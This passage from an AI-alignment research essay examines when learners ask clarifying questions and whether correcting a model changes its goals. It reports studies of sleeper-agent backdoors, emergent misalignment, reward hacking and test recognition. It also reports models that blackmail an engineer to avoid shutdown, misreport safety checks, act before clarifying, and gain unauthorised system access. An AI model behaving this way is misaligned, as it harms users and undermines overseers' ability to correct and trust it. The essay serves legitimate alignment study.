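- the raw score of the action it had drawn was low
- the probabilities were spread widely over the actions

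"Low" was defined relative to training. When the threshold was set at the value the agent had fallen below in 20% of its training steps, the agent also asked in about 20% of steps on the new levels.

All five rules improved on no help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and none did significantly better than the others. But the agent asked most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had not ended as usual. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was what distinguished the new levels from the old ones.

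The researchers then tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map training observations into as small a sphere as possible and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. A version using the game image barely did better than the five rules. A version using the agent's internal features (the numbers in the next-to-last layer of its network) did clearly better.

However, an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, significantly outperformed all five uncertainty rules and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because some random requests come early in a level, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin. The version of Deep-SVDD that used internal features also asked throughout the level, but its requests had no apparent connection to the coin.

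To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two controllers directly on levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, a controller chose between the agent's action and the expert's. This is impractical because designers usually don't have the new situations in advance. Both controllers did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone.

The controller that saw the game image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that saw only the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

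Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and the agent could earn the full reward by running right, so the training method gave it no incentive to track the coin. If so, misplacing the coin doesn't change the features, and no rule based on them can respond to it. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from the timing of the controllers' queries. Training a classifier to find the coin using only the agent's features would be a more direct test.

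The expert's help also left the rival goal of going right intact, because the agent took the recommended action for one step and learned nothing from it. The agent scored higher because it handed over control at good moments. The researchers leave to future work whether such an agent would abandon that goal if it learned from the expert's answers.

### Models that picked the right photographs

Tamkin and colleagues had found two years earlier that some models choose informative questions without any special method. One of their tests used images made by other researchers, who had pasted photographed land birds and water birds onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of the land birds appeared on land and 95% of the water birds on water, so sorting by background gave nearly the same labels as sorting by bird. In the test pictures, half the birds were on the wrong background.

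Each model had been pretrained on a large general collection of images or text. It began with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled pictures. The model repeatedly selected the pictures it was least confident about for labelling, then trained again on the enlarged set. The main comparison was with the same model given labels for randomly chosen pictures.

| Task | Possible source of error | Gain in accuracy over random choice | Reduction in labels needed |
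|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | Background | 11 points | 5 times fewer |
| Animals in wildlife cameras | New camera locations | 9 points | 1.8 times fewer |
| Whether a photograph includes a person | Trees and buildings nearby | 2 points | 1.6 times fewer |
| Star ratings of product reviews | New reviewers | 1 point | 1.3 times fewer |

The bird model requested labels for mismatched pictures, such as a water bird on land, far more often than chance, although nothing in the data marked them as special. Its accuracy on those pictures rose by 25 points on average. When the researchers repeated the image experiments with models that had not been pretrained, letting the models choose pictures either didn't help or lowered performance. The amount of pretraining sometimes mattered too. On the wildlife pictures, a model pretrained on a smaller collection did no better when it chose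 pictures than when it received them at random.

The models used the same kind of uncertainty that had failed to help the CoinRun agent ask at the right time. The proposed explanation is that pretraining gives a model separate features for the bird and the background. Suppose a water bird and a water background each add 2 to the score for "water bird", while a land bird and a land background each subtract 2. A water bird on water scores 4, which a standard classifier converts to a confidence of about 98%. A water bird on land scores 0, which gives 50%. The model is therefore least confident about the pictures that separate the two rules. If a model's features mix the bird with the background, the two can't cancel out, and low confidence may mean only that a picture is blurred.

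Tamkin and colleagues checked this by training simple classifiers to tell the four combinations of bird and background apart using a model's internal features. The classifiers were right about 40% of the time with pretrained features and 31% with features from a model that had not been pretrained, compared with 25% for guessing. This supports the explanation, but 40% is far from clean separation, so other effects of pretraining may also play a part. The advantage of choosing also shrank as mismatched pictures became more common, as expected if the benefit comes from finding rare, informative cases.

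The method failed on images very different from those used in pretraining. For tissue samples that might contain tumours and for satellite photographs, the pictures it chose worked no better than randomly chosen ones, and sometimes worse. This fits the diagnosis of the CoinRun agent, since both learners probably lacked features for what mattered. But a game-playing agent differs from an image classifier in many other ways, so giving a CoinRun agent pretrained vision would test this explanation more directly.

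A learner that picks its queries from a pool is also limited by what the pool contains. The bird model could query a picture of a water bird on land because 5% of the birds were on the wrong background. If none had been, it would have had no such picture to query, however good its features were. The CoinRun training levels had this gap, since the coin was always at the end of the level.

### Language models as interviewers

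Language models can write their own questions, so they aren't limited to choosing from a pool. They have also learned from far more varied material than image models have, and if the argument from shared concepts is right, they should have a fair idea of what people tend to care about.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this with 388 people. GPT-4, now a very old model, interviewed participants for five minutes. The participants and the model then separately judged the same test cases:

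- whether the participant would want to read each of 16 articles
- whether it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in each of 28 situations
- whether each of 54 email addresses was well formed

The score was based on how much probability the model gave to the participant's actual answers, and how quickly that probability rose during the interview. Participants in the interviews either labelled made-up examples, answered yes-or-no questions or answered open-ended questions. Other participants spent the five minutes writing instructions. For the articles, two further groups labelled existing examples.

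Open-ended questions did better than the alternatives for articles and email addresses, and about as well as written instructions for the stolen bread case. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing instructions. They also made similar judgements whether or not a model had interviewed them, so the interviews didn't noticeably change what they wanted.

Participants reported that the interviews raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. This is some evidence that a language model can find gaps the person has overlooked. But an average score over ordinary cases wouldn't show whether the model had missed one very important consideration.

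How well a model chooses questions can also depend on how it weighs the possibilities. Kobalczyk and colleagues had a model choose questions that split a list of animals. The method worked better when it treated the listed animals as equally likely than when it used the model's own probabilities, because the model often favoured animals the player did not have in mind. Asking the model for a "diverse and representative" list made the list more varied, especially when it was short.

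A more capable model gained less from this method, so newer models may need less help to choose good questions. But if every possibility on the list were a rule about brightness, a question chosen to split the list evenly would also be about brightness.

### When models ask, and what they ask about

Benchmarks from 2026 show that language models often don't ask any questions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests with several reasonable meanings. For example, "senior" employees could be the oldest, the highest in rank or those who joined first. A simulated user had a short list of preferences that determined the intended meaning. The user revealed a preference only when the model asked about it or gave an answer that violated it.

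When nothing indicated that a request was ambiguous, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually answered straight away. Telling GPT-5.4 to ask when it detected ambiguity reduced its wrong assumptions but led to many useless questions. The researchers then used 600 earlier conversations to find common mistakes and write more precise instructions. On ambiguous factual questions, the results for GPT-5.4 were as follows:

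| Average per conversation, unless shown as a percentage | No instruction | Told to ask | Refined instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions (later ones count more) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Conversations with none of these faults | 32% | 25% | 39% |
| Final answers that were correct | 63% | 60% | 65% |

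Even with the refined instructions, about three in five conversations contained a wrong assumption or a useless question. Instructing the model to ask reduced wrong assumptions by about two-thirds, so it could often find the ambiguity when told to look for it.

The tendency to act first is more serious when an agent can change things. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 495 runs in which agents should have asked a clarifying question before making any changes. In 38.8% of them, the agent changed something first. In 56.8%, it made no change and asked a question that distinguished between the possible targets. On unambiguous tasks, the models asked unnecessary questions in 2.6% to 17.3% of runs, and a policy of always asking would increase that rate.

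*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) removed requirements from agents' instructions and let the agents ask for them. In some failures, the agent lacked the rule for sorting objects into boxes and chose a box without asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) studied 300 sessions of long office tasks and found that 72% of the agents' first questions came between a quarter and halfway through the work. This is earlier than the point where the CoinRun agent reaches its wall, but by then an agent may already have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

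When models ask questions, they often choose the wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 5,251 problems that each lacked one or more facts. Suppose a model must identify a swimming animal that could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is enough to identify any of the four. In most of the problems, the model could request only facts from a fixed list, so the researchers could check whether it had collected enough information separately from whether it gave the right answer.

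The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, classified an incomplete logic problem as complete only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right pair of facts in more than 40% of these problems, or the right three in more than 20% of problems with three missing. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only modestly.

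A bad first question did little harm if the next one was good. For 12 of 14 models, the chance of eventually collecting enough information was then within five percentage points of the chance after a good first question. A model was more likely to recover this way if its written reasoning had already mentioned the facts it needed. A general awareness that information was missing made almost no difference. This supports the tank story's distinction between knowing that there is doubt and knowing what the doubt is about.

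In twenty questions, the models also often failed to separate the last few candidates, which were similar, even though their early questions had eliminated most of the others. Rival goals that survive a long series of questions are likely to be similar too, since earlier questions would have eliminated any that differed in obvious ways.

Models differ in whether they ask for too much clarification or too little. *LHAW* (2026) examined trials of long tasks in which agents had asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification in 38% of its trials, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. Across all models, agents asked for too little in 26% of these trials, and in 48% of those where the task failed.

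Training can improve both the decision to ask and the choice of question. In Li, Wu and Meng (2026), *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, instructions alone led models either to ask about every request or to ask vague questions. The researchers therefore trained with two rewards, one for questions with informative answers, like the reward Deng and colleagues used, and one for asking when a request is ambiguous and answering when it isn't. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about software tasks, favouring questions that affect the result and that users can answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

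### Whether the answers change the result

A question eliminates a rival only if the learner uses the answer. In Huang and colleagues' logic problems, models solved the problems when given all the missing facts, so their failures came from asking poor questions. In twenty questions, however, models that read the same completed dialogue differed in how often they identified the object. In medical problems based on diagnostic decision trees, models did worse when they asked the right questions in the wrong order, even if they eventually collected every fact they needed.

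Using the answers is harder in long tasks. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users put 74 web tasks, such as ordering food or planning a trip, into their own words. Some users left out requirements or added new ones. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, completed an average of 69% of the requirements when given the original instructions and 44% when given the simulated users' versions. The models asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

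Better questions would have prevented only some of the failures. In 17% of the cases where a model did worse than with the original instruction, the errors involved only requirements the user had never mentioned. In 60%, the model acted on what the user said and still got something wrong. When the researchers required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its completion rate on the users' requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%.

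Forced questions also lowered its completion rate from 58% to 47% on tasks such as sending an email, because the simulated users answered with constraints that were not in the original instructions. This drop is hard to interpret because the automatic check was based on the original task, so an agent could lose points by doing what the user had just asked.

An agent can also succeed without resolving the ambiguity. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tested agents that had to work out from first-person video which item a user meant and then select it on a website. One model, Terra, selected the right item in 23 of the runs under review. In 20 of these, at least two items still fitted the request when it chose, and it had received an answer that settled which item the user meant in only one. A score based only on the final selection would overstate how well the model understood requests, because most of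 its correct selections were guesses.

### Ambiguities nobody planted

Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can find an ambiguity that the designers already know about. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task and listed them. A simulated human answers only questions about items on the list. Dutta and colleagues' simulated user responds to any other question by telling the model to use its best judgement, and the question counts as irrelevant. The training methods also rely on knowing which requests are ambiguous or what the right answer is.

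This is a reasonable way to measure whether a model wastes a user's time, but it gives no credit for noticing something the designers missed. If the army in the tank story had written such a benchmark, its list might have included camouflage and distance but not the weather, and a question about the weather would have counted as irrelevant. The bird photographs have a similar limitation. Nobody told the model that the background mattered, but the researchers who edited the pictures had chosen that misleading feature and made sure the pool contained examples to expose it.

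The interviews by Li, Tamkin and colleagues come closer to a real test, because no designer had chosen the participants' preferences. But the researchers wrote both the situations about stolen bread and the email addresses, so an important consideration they hadn't thought of would probably not have affected the scores.

A better test would use cases like the bubbles on the microscope slides, where people discovered the ambiguity only after training a system. The learner would receive the original data and task, but not the discovery. It could ask, say, 20 questions, and judges who knew about the ambiguity would check whether any of them would have exposed it. Irrelevant questions would only use up the limit, so a learner that asked about wind and elevation first could run out before asking a useful one. The cases would have to be more recent than the learner's training data, since a language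 model may well have read about older ones like the tanks.

The results would need to be compared with those from randomly chosen questions, because random asking did better than the uncertainty rules in CoinRun, and with those from human experts who see the same data. If a learner asked only what the experts would have asked, it would save them work but miss the same problems. If it regularly found problems that they missed, that would be strong evidence against the view that querying leaves the important ambiguities unresolved. Even then, the test could include only ambiguities that somebody eventually discovered.

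## Whether correcting a trained model changes its goal or only its behaviour in the corrected situations

Even a well-chosen query helps only if the answer changes the learner. A trained network has no list of goals from which developers could delete the wrong one, so they add the corrected case to the training data and adjust the weights until the network gets that case right. This doesn't determine what the network does in other cases.

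Suppose an AI assistant skips safety checks and then reports that it ran them. Its developers catch this in conversations with users and retrain it on honest reports. The assistant may now report honestly everywhere, or it may do so in conversations but still misreport when it works alone on a company's files. The developers can't tell which from the conversations, because the assistant reports honestly there in both cases.

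Developers can't simply look up a network's goal, so researchers usually judge by behaviour. By that standard, a correction has changed the goal if the network also behaves as intended in situations unlike the corrected ones.

### Two ways to lower the same error

Training error counts only the cases in the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) suggests that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) lowers this error by both shifting the model's general tendencies and creating tendencies tied to particular features of the input, such as a code template or an instruction to play a role. The paper proposes this to explain how models pick up bad behaviour, but the same reasoning applies to removing it.

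A simplified calculation shows how correction can change both an assistant's general tendency and its behaviour in the corrected setting. Suppose the assistant's tendency to misreport is the sum of two numbers, one general and one specific to the setting. A sum of 4 means it misreports about 98% of the time, 0 means half the time and −4 means about 2%. At first the general number is 4 and all the specific numbers are 0. The developers then correct the assistant in chats until the sum there is −4. Standard training moves each number in proportion to its effect on the error. In a chat both numbers have the same effect, so each falls by 4. The general number is now 0, so the assistant still misreports half the time in settings where nobody has corrected it. More correction in chats would change this little, because the assistant now makes few errors there.

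Correcting the assistant in several settings at once shifts more of the change to the general number. With three settings, every correction lowers the general number, but only a third of the corrections lower any one specific number. The general number falls by 6 and each specific number by 2, so the assistant misreports about 12% of the time in an uncorrected setting. With seven corrected settings, that rate is about 5%.

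Real networks have billions of weights, and nobody can easily tell which of them encode a general tendency. But the calculation shows that a correction can partly change behaviour in uncorrected situations, and can change it more if the corrected cases are varied.

### Patching and the nearest unblocked strategy

Developers often fix faults one at a time as they appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky worries that if they forbid a system's preferred bad plan, it may switch to the most similar plan they haven't forbidden, a problem known as the nearest unblocked strategy.

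Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imagined AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise all prohibited drugs, it considers inventing a new one. They forbid it to drug people by force, and it plans to pay humans to do so, then to run advertisements for heroin. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping with the garbage, and all seems well. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

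Each penalty removes one plan but leaves the goal that made the plan attractive. Similar plans serve that goal almost as well, so the model will probably choose one of them next.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, the system must search for whatever scores best by some criterion. Second, there must be too many possible plans for anyone to describe all those similar to a forbidden one. Designers who forbid a noughts-and-crosses program to play in the centre can check that no other square works almost the same way, but they can't list every chemical that works like heroin. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. The rules of chess define a win, so nobody has to keep correcting a chess program's definition of winning.

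Arbital concludes that a system should choose among kinds of plan that people have approved, instead of among everything they haven't yet forbidden. One commenter accepts the argument but doubts that sensible developers would build a system to maximise an explicit goal with a list of exceptions, because that design is plainly unworkable. The reply is that other designs may also end up searching for the highest-scoring plan.

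Today's developers mostly correct models with examples instead of writing penalties into a formula, and a model can generalise from examples. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one. The paper proposes treating such rules as examples from which the robot infers the general rule that it shouldn't break vases. It is an open question whether this could work for less obvious rules. For example, a robot that has learned not to vacuum the cat or bleach paintings would ideally infer that it shouldn't imprison small children.

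One commenter there expects networks to generalise well, because training tends to find simple rules first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white vases. Another points out that this tendency favours the unintended rule when that rule is simpler. The misreporting assistant could learn "avoid whatever people can catch", which is short and fits every correction it will receive, because people correct only the mistakes they catch.

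AI systems now do some of this correction themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, such as privacy violations, one kind at a time. For all ten, it found fixes that raised the target scores without making the models less capable. These higher scores don't establish that a model's goal changed, because a model that had only learned ten separate exceptions would also score higher.

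### Early evidence from games and planted triggers

Older experiments with game-playing agents measured how much variety in training it takes to prevent a wrong goal. CoinRun agents went for the coin far more reliably when it was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, and more variety helped further. In mazes, Langosco and colleagues instead moved the cheese around within a region in the upper right corner. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere as this region grew, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. A few cases spread over a whole level may therefore do more to prevent a wrong goal than many cases close together, though the two games differ in other ways. The agents had the varied levels from the start of training, so the results show how to prevent a wrong goal, which may be easier than removing one.

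The same experiments suggest that an agent may not have a single goal to correct. The CoinRun agents had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall where the level ended, and the coin had no clear effect on them. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimates fell. A correction that fixed the critic might therefore leave the actor with the wrong goal.

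Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could pick up shields for protection, but only apples earned points. Training games lasted 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present. In 200-step games, the agent usually destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

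Another of their agents shows that feedback can be available without having any effect. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses. During training, it had never needed to stop following its partner when it lost points.

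An agent that keeps learning can recover from a wrong goal, but perhaps too late. Shah and colleagues placed one in a world where trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learned to chop trees as fast as possible, cut nearly all of them down, and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could die out permanently, the agent drove them to extinction and could never recover.

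In the best-known early result for language models, Hubinger and colleagues in 2024 deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved maliciously only when a particular trigger appeared. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this behaviour persisted through further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke the fault. Correction can therefore leave a conditional behaviour in place. But because the researchers had planted the behaviour, the experiment couldn't show how often ordinary training produces it by accident.

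### Faults that return with a cue

More recent work has found conditional behaviour that nobody planted deliberately. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis, lie and give dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general.

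Dubiński and colleagues tested several ways of preventing or correcting it. They asked each model ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck, then asked them again with a cue that resembled the bad training data. The first three rows below are for GPT-4o and the last is for GPT-4.1, both now old models.

| Bad training data | Attempted remedy | Bad answers without a cue | Bad answers with a cue |
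|---|---|---|---|
| Fish recipes containing poison (20% of the data) | Mix in safe recipes without fish | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a boring fishing trip |
| Insecure code (20% of the data) | Mix in helpful conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer had to be formatted as code |
| Insecure code | Train on 10,000 helpful conversations afterwards | Near 0% | 0.41% when the answer had to be formatted as code |
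| Insecure code | Have the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% when the question mentioned a class |

The third row comes closest to correcting a model after the fact, and its result is more encouraging than the others. With the cue, about four answers in a thousand were bad, roughly ten times the rate without it. A model trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave bad answers a quarter of the time with the same cue, so later training seems to have removed most of the fault even where the cue was present. The remaining bad answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

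The cues that trigger bad behaviour can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look acceptable, in the hope that the model won't adopt it more generally. The training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. When the researchers asked for a name in that format, models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Seven of ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time, but nearly always when given the training instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Many did so even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", because that instruction shared words with the one used in training.

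These were small experiments with artificial data. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic case in November 2025. Their models had learned to hack rewards, for example by making software tests pass without solving the problem, and this had led to broader misbehaviour. Anthropic then gave the models standard safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misbehaviour fell to zero in chat-like tests, but as much as 70% of it remained in agentic tests, where the model uses tools to carry out a task.

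On the worst of the agentic tests, correction in chats removed only about 30% of the fault. This is strong evidence that correcting a model's behaviour in one kind of situation can leave it largely uncorrected in another, even when both are everyday uses of such models. It is weaker evidence that correction can't change agentic behaviour at all, because some of the improvement carried over and the safety training contained no agentic cases.

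*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks but showed almost no other misalignment. The proposed explanation is that the model had learned a collection of tricks for different contexts and only a slight general drive to use them. Developers might have to remove such a model's tricks one by one, because it has little general tendency to cheat that they could correct instead. A fault confined to coding tricks is less dangerous than a broad one, though.

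### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that correction can carry over to uncorrected situations. Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper attributes this mainly to a gap in the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools.

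The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas like those in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Next, they used extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning to generate new responses, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of responses, but explained why more often in the second. Third, they trained the model on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

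| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users on their dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Training on the advice conversations did, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misbehaviour in an older version of the audit. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on test-like dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

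The fall from 15% to 3% suggests that reasons help, since both sets of examples showed the assistant resisting temptation. But reasons don't seem to be enough, because the larger set of test-like dilemmas included them and still didn't improve the audit results. The advice conversations combined reasons with situations far from the test, in which the user had to act instead of the AI. The advice also had to be good to be of much use. When the conversations were prepared, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

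Other kinds of variety also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to some of the training conversations, misbehaviour in the agentic tests fell faster, even though the tools were of no use for the user's request. Training models on both documents about the constitution and stories of AI characters who behaved well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

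Even so, part of what the models had learned was tied to the name Claude. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the good behaviour seems to belong to a character called Claude, and models don't always see themselves as playing that character.

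OpenAI had less success with a similar approach in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs made good choices, a second on the same number of documents in which AIs made bad choices, and a third on neither set. The documents also explained why each AI had rejected the alternative. All three copies then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. The copies differed as expected on questions close to the documents. In more realistic chat tests, the first two usually scored about the same, and in agentic tests the averages for all three did not differ significantly.

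This counts against the idea that any training text with reasons in it will carry over. However, OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Kutasov and colleagues followed training on their documents with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness and found that the two worked well together. Documents may give a model ideas about good behaviour that it applies widely only after further training. OpenAI also tested only one type of document.

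A model can agree with a reason without acting on it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, in the hope that it would then learn to hack rewards without becoming worse in other ways. The model endorsed the idea when asked, but training that rewarded hacking still made it broadly misaligned. Putting a similar message in the prompt during that training prevented this. Asking a model whether it accepts a principle is therefore a poor test of whether the principle guides its behaviour.

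Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the problem as unsolved at Anthropic in December 2026. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment, not an experiment, but it comes from a team that investigates why Anthropic's own models misbehave, and it is more recent than the encouraging results from May.

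### Corrections that hold only in tests

The most troublesome cue for a model to rely on may be that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0% in Anthropic's tests. But *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same work, explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests. If a model can tell tests from real use, the goal "behave well when this looks like a test" can fit nearly every correction, because developers make most corrections in situations they have set up themselves.

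Known faults have also reappeared outside tests of this kind. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in reports on earlier models. Identifying the faults had not been enough to remove them, but these incidents don't show whether a correction had failed or developers had never made a suitable one.

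### Experiments that would separate the two readings

The pessimistic reading of this evidence is that correction mostly teaches exceptions, and apparent successes come from tests that lack the right cue. The optimistic reading is that correction works if it conveys reasons and covers varied cases, and that it failed where it did neither. The pessimistic reading does not easily explain why advice to users improved an AI's own conduct in agentic tests. The optimistic reading fits that result, but it could be made to fit almost any failure, because one can always say afterwards that the cases weren't varied enough or the reasons weren't good enough.

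A fairer test would separately vary the range of settings and the reasons given. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same number of corrections, with the same correct actions. Some copies would get corrections from one setting and others from many. Within each group, some would see no reasons, some good reasons and some equally long reasons taken from other cases. The mismatched reasons would show whether the content matters or whether any extra text helps. If good reasons improve behaviour in new settings even when all the corrections come from one setting, their benefit doesn't depend on variety. If only variety helps, developers need broader coverage more than better explanations. *Teaching Claude Why* changed several of these factors at once, so it can't separate their effects.

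The new settings should include cues that the correctors don't know about. One team could give a model a fault, with or without a trigger, and a second team could try to correct it without seeing the original training data. The first team would then test the model with the relevant cues and compare it with another model trained without the faulty data. If the corrected model behaved no worse, even with the cues, the correction would have extended well beyond the cases the second team saw.

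*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) shows how part of this experiment could be run. It traced unintended behaviour to particular portions of the training data. For example, some models had learned to reject true statements because their data contained many examples of rejecting false ones. Removing those examples reduced the fault, and so did adding examples of accepting true statements. Adding examples is a form of correction, and comparing its effect with that of removal shows how close correction comes to undoing the original training. Researchers would still need to check whether the fault returns when a question resembles the removed examples.

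Researchers could also test a correction by retraining the model on bad examples, counting how many it takes to bring the fault back, and comparing this with the number needed to create the fault in a model that never had it. If the fault returns after far fewer examples, the old tendency was probably still there. If the fault is hard to bring back, the result is less conclusive, because a cue in another setting could still trigger it.

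All these tests would need to allow for the possibility that the model suspects it is being tested. Lindsey's team has tried to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of evaluations by steering it, which means changing its internal activity as it runs. Researchers could compare a corrected model's behaviour with and without this steering. If the model misbehaved more with steering, that would suggest the correction depended on recognising a test, provided the same steering didn't also make an uncorrected model behave worse for unrelated reasons.

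Researchers could measure a model's behaviour during the correction as well as afterwards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. If researchers tracked misreporting in chats and in agentic work throughout the correction, they could see whether it fell in both or only in chats. If it fell only in chats, they could add agentic cases before training ended.
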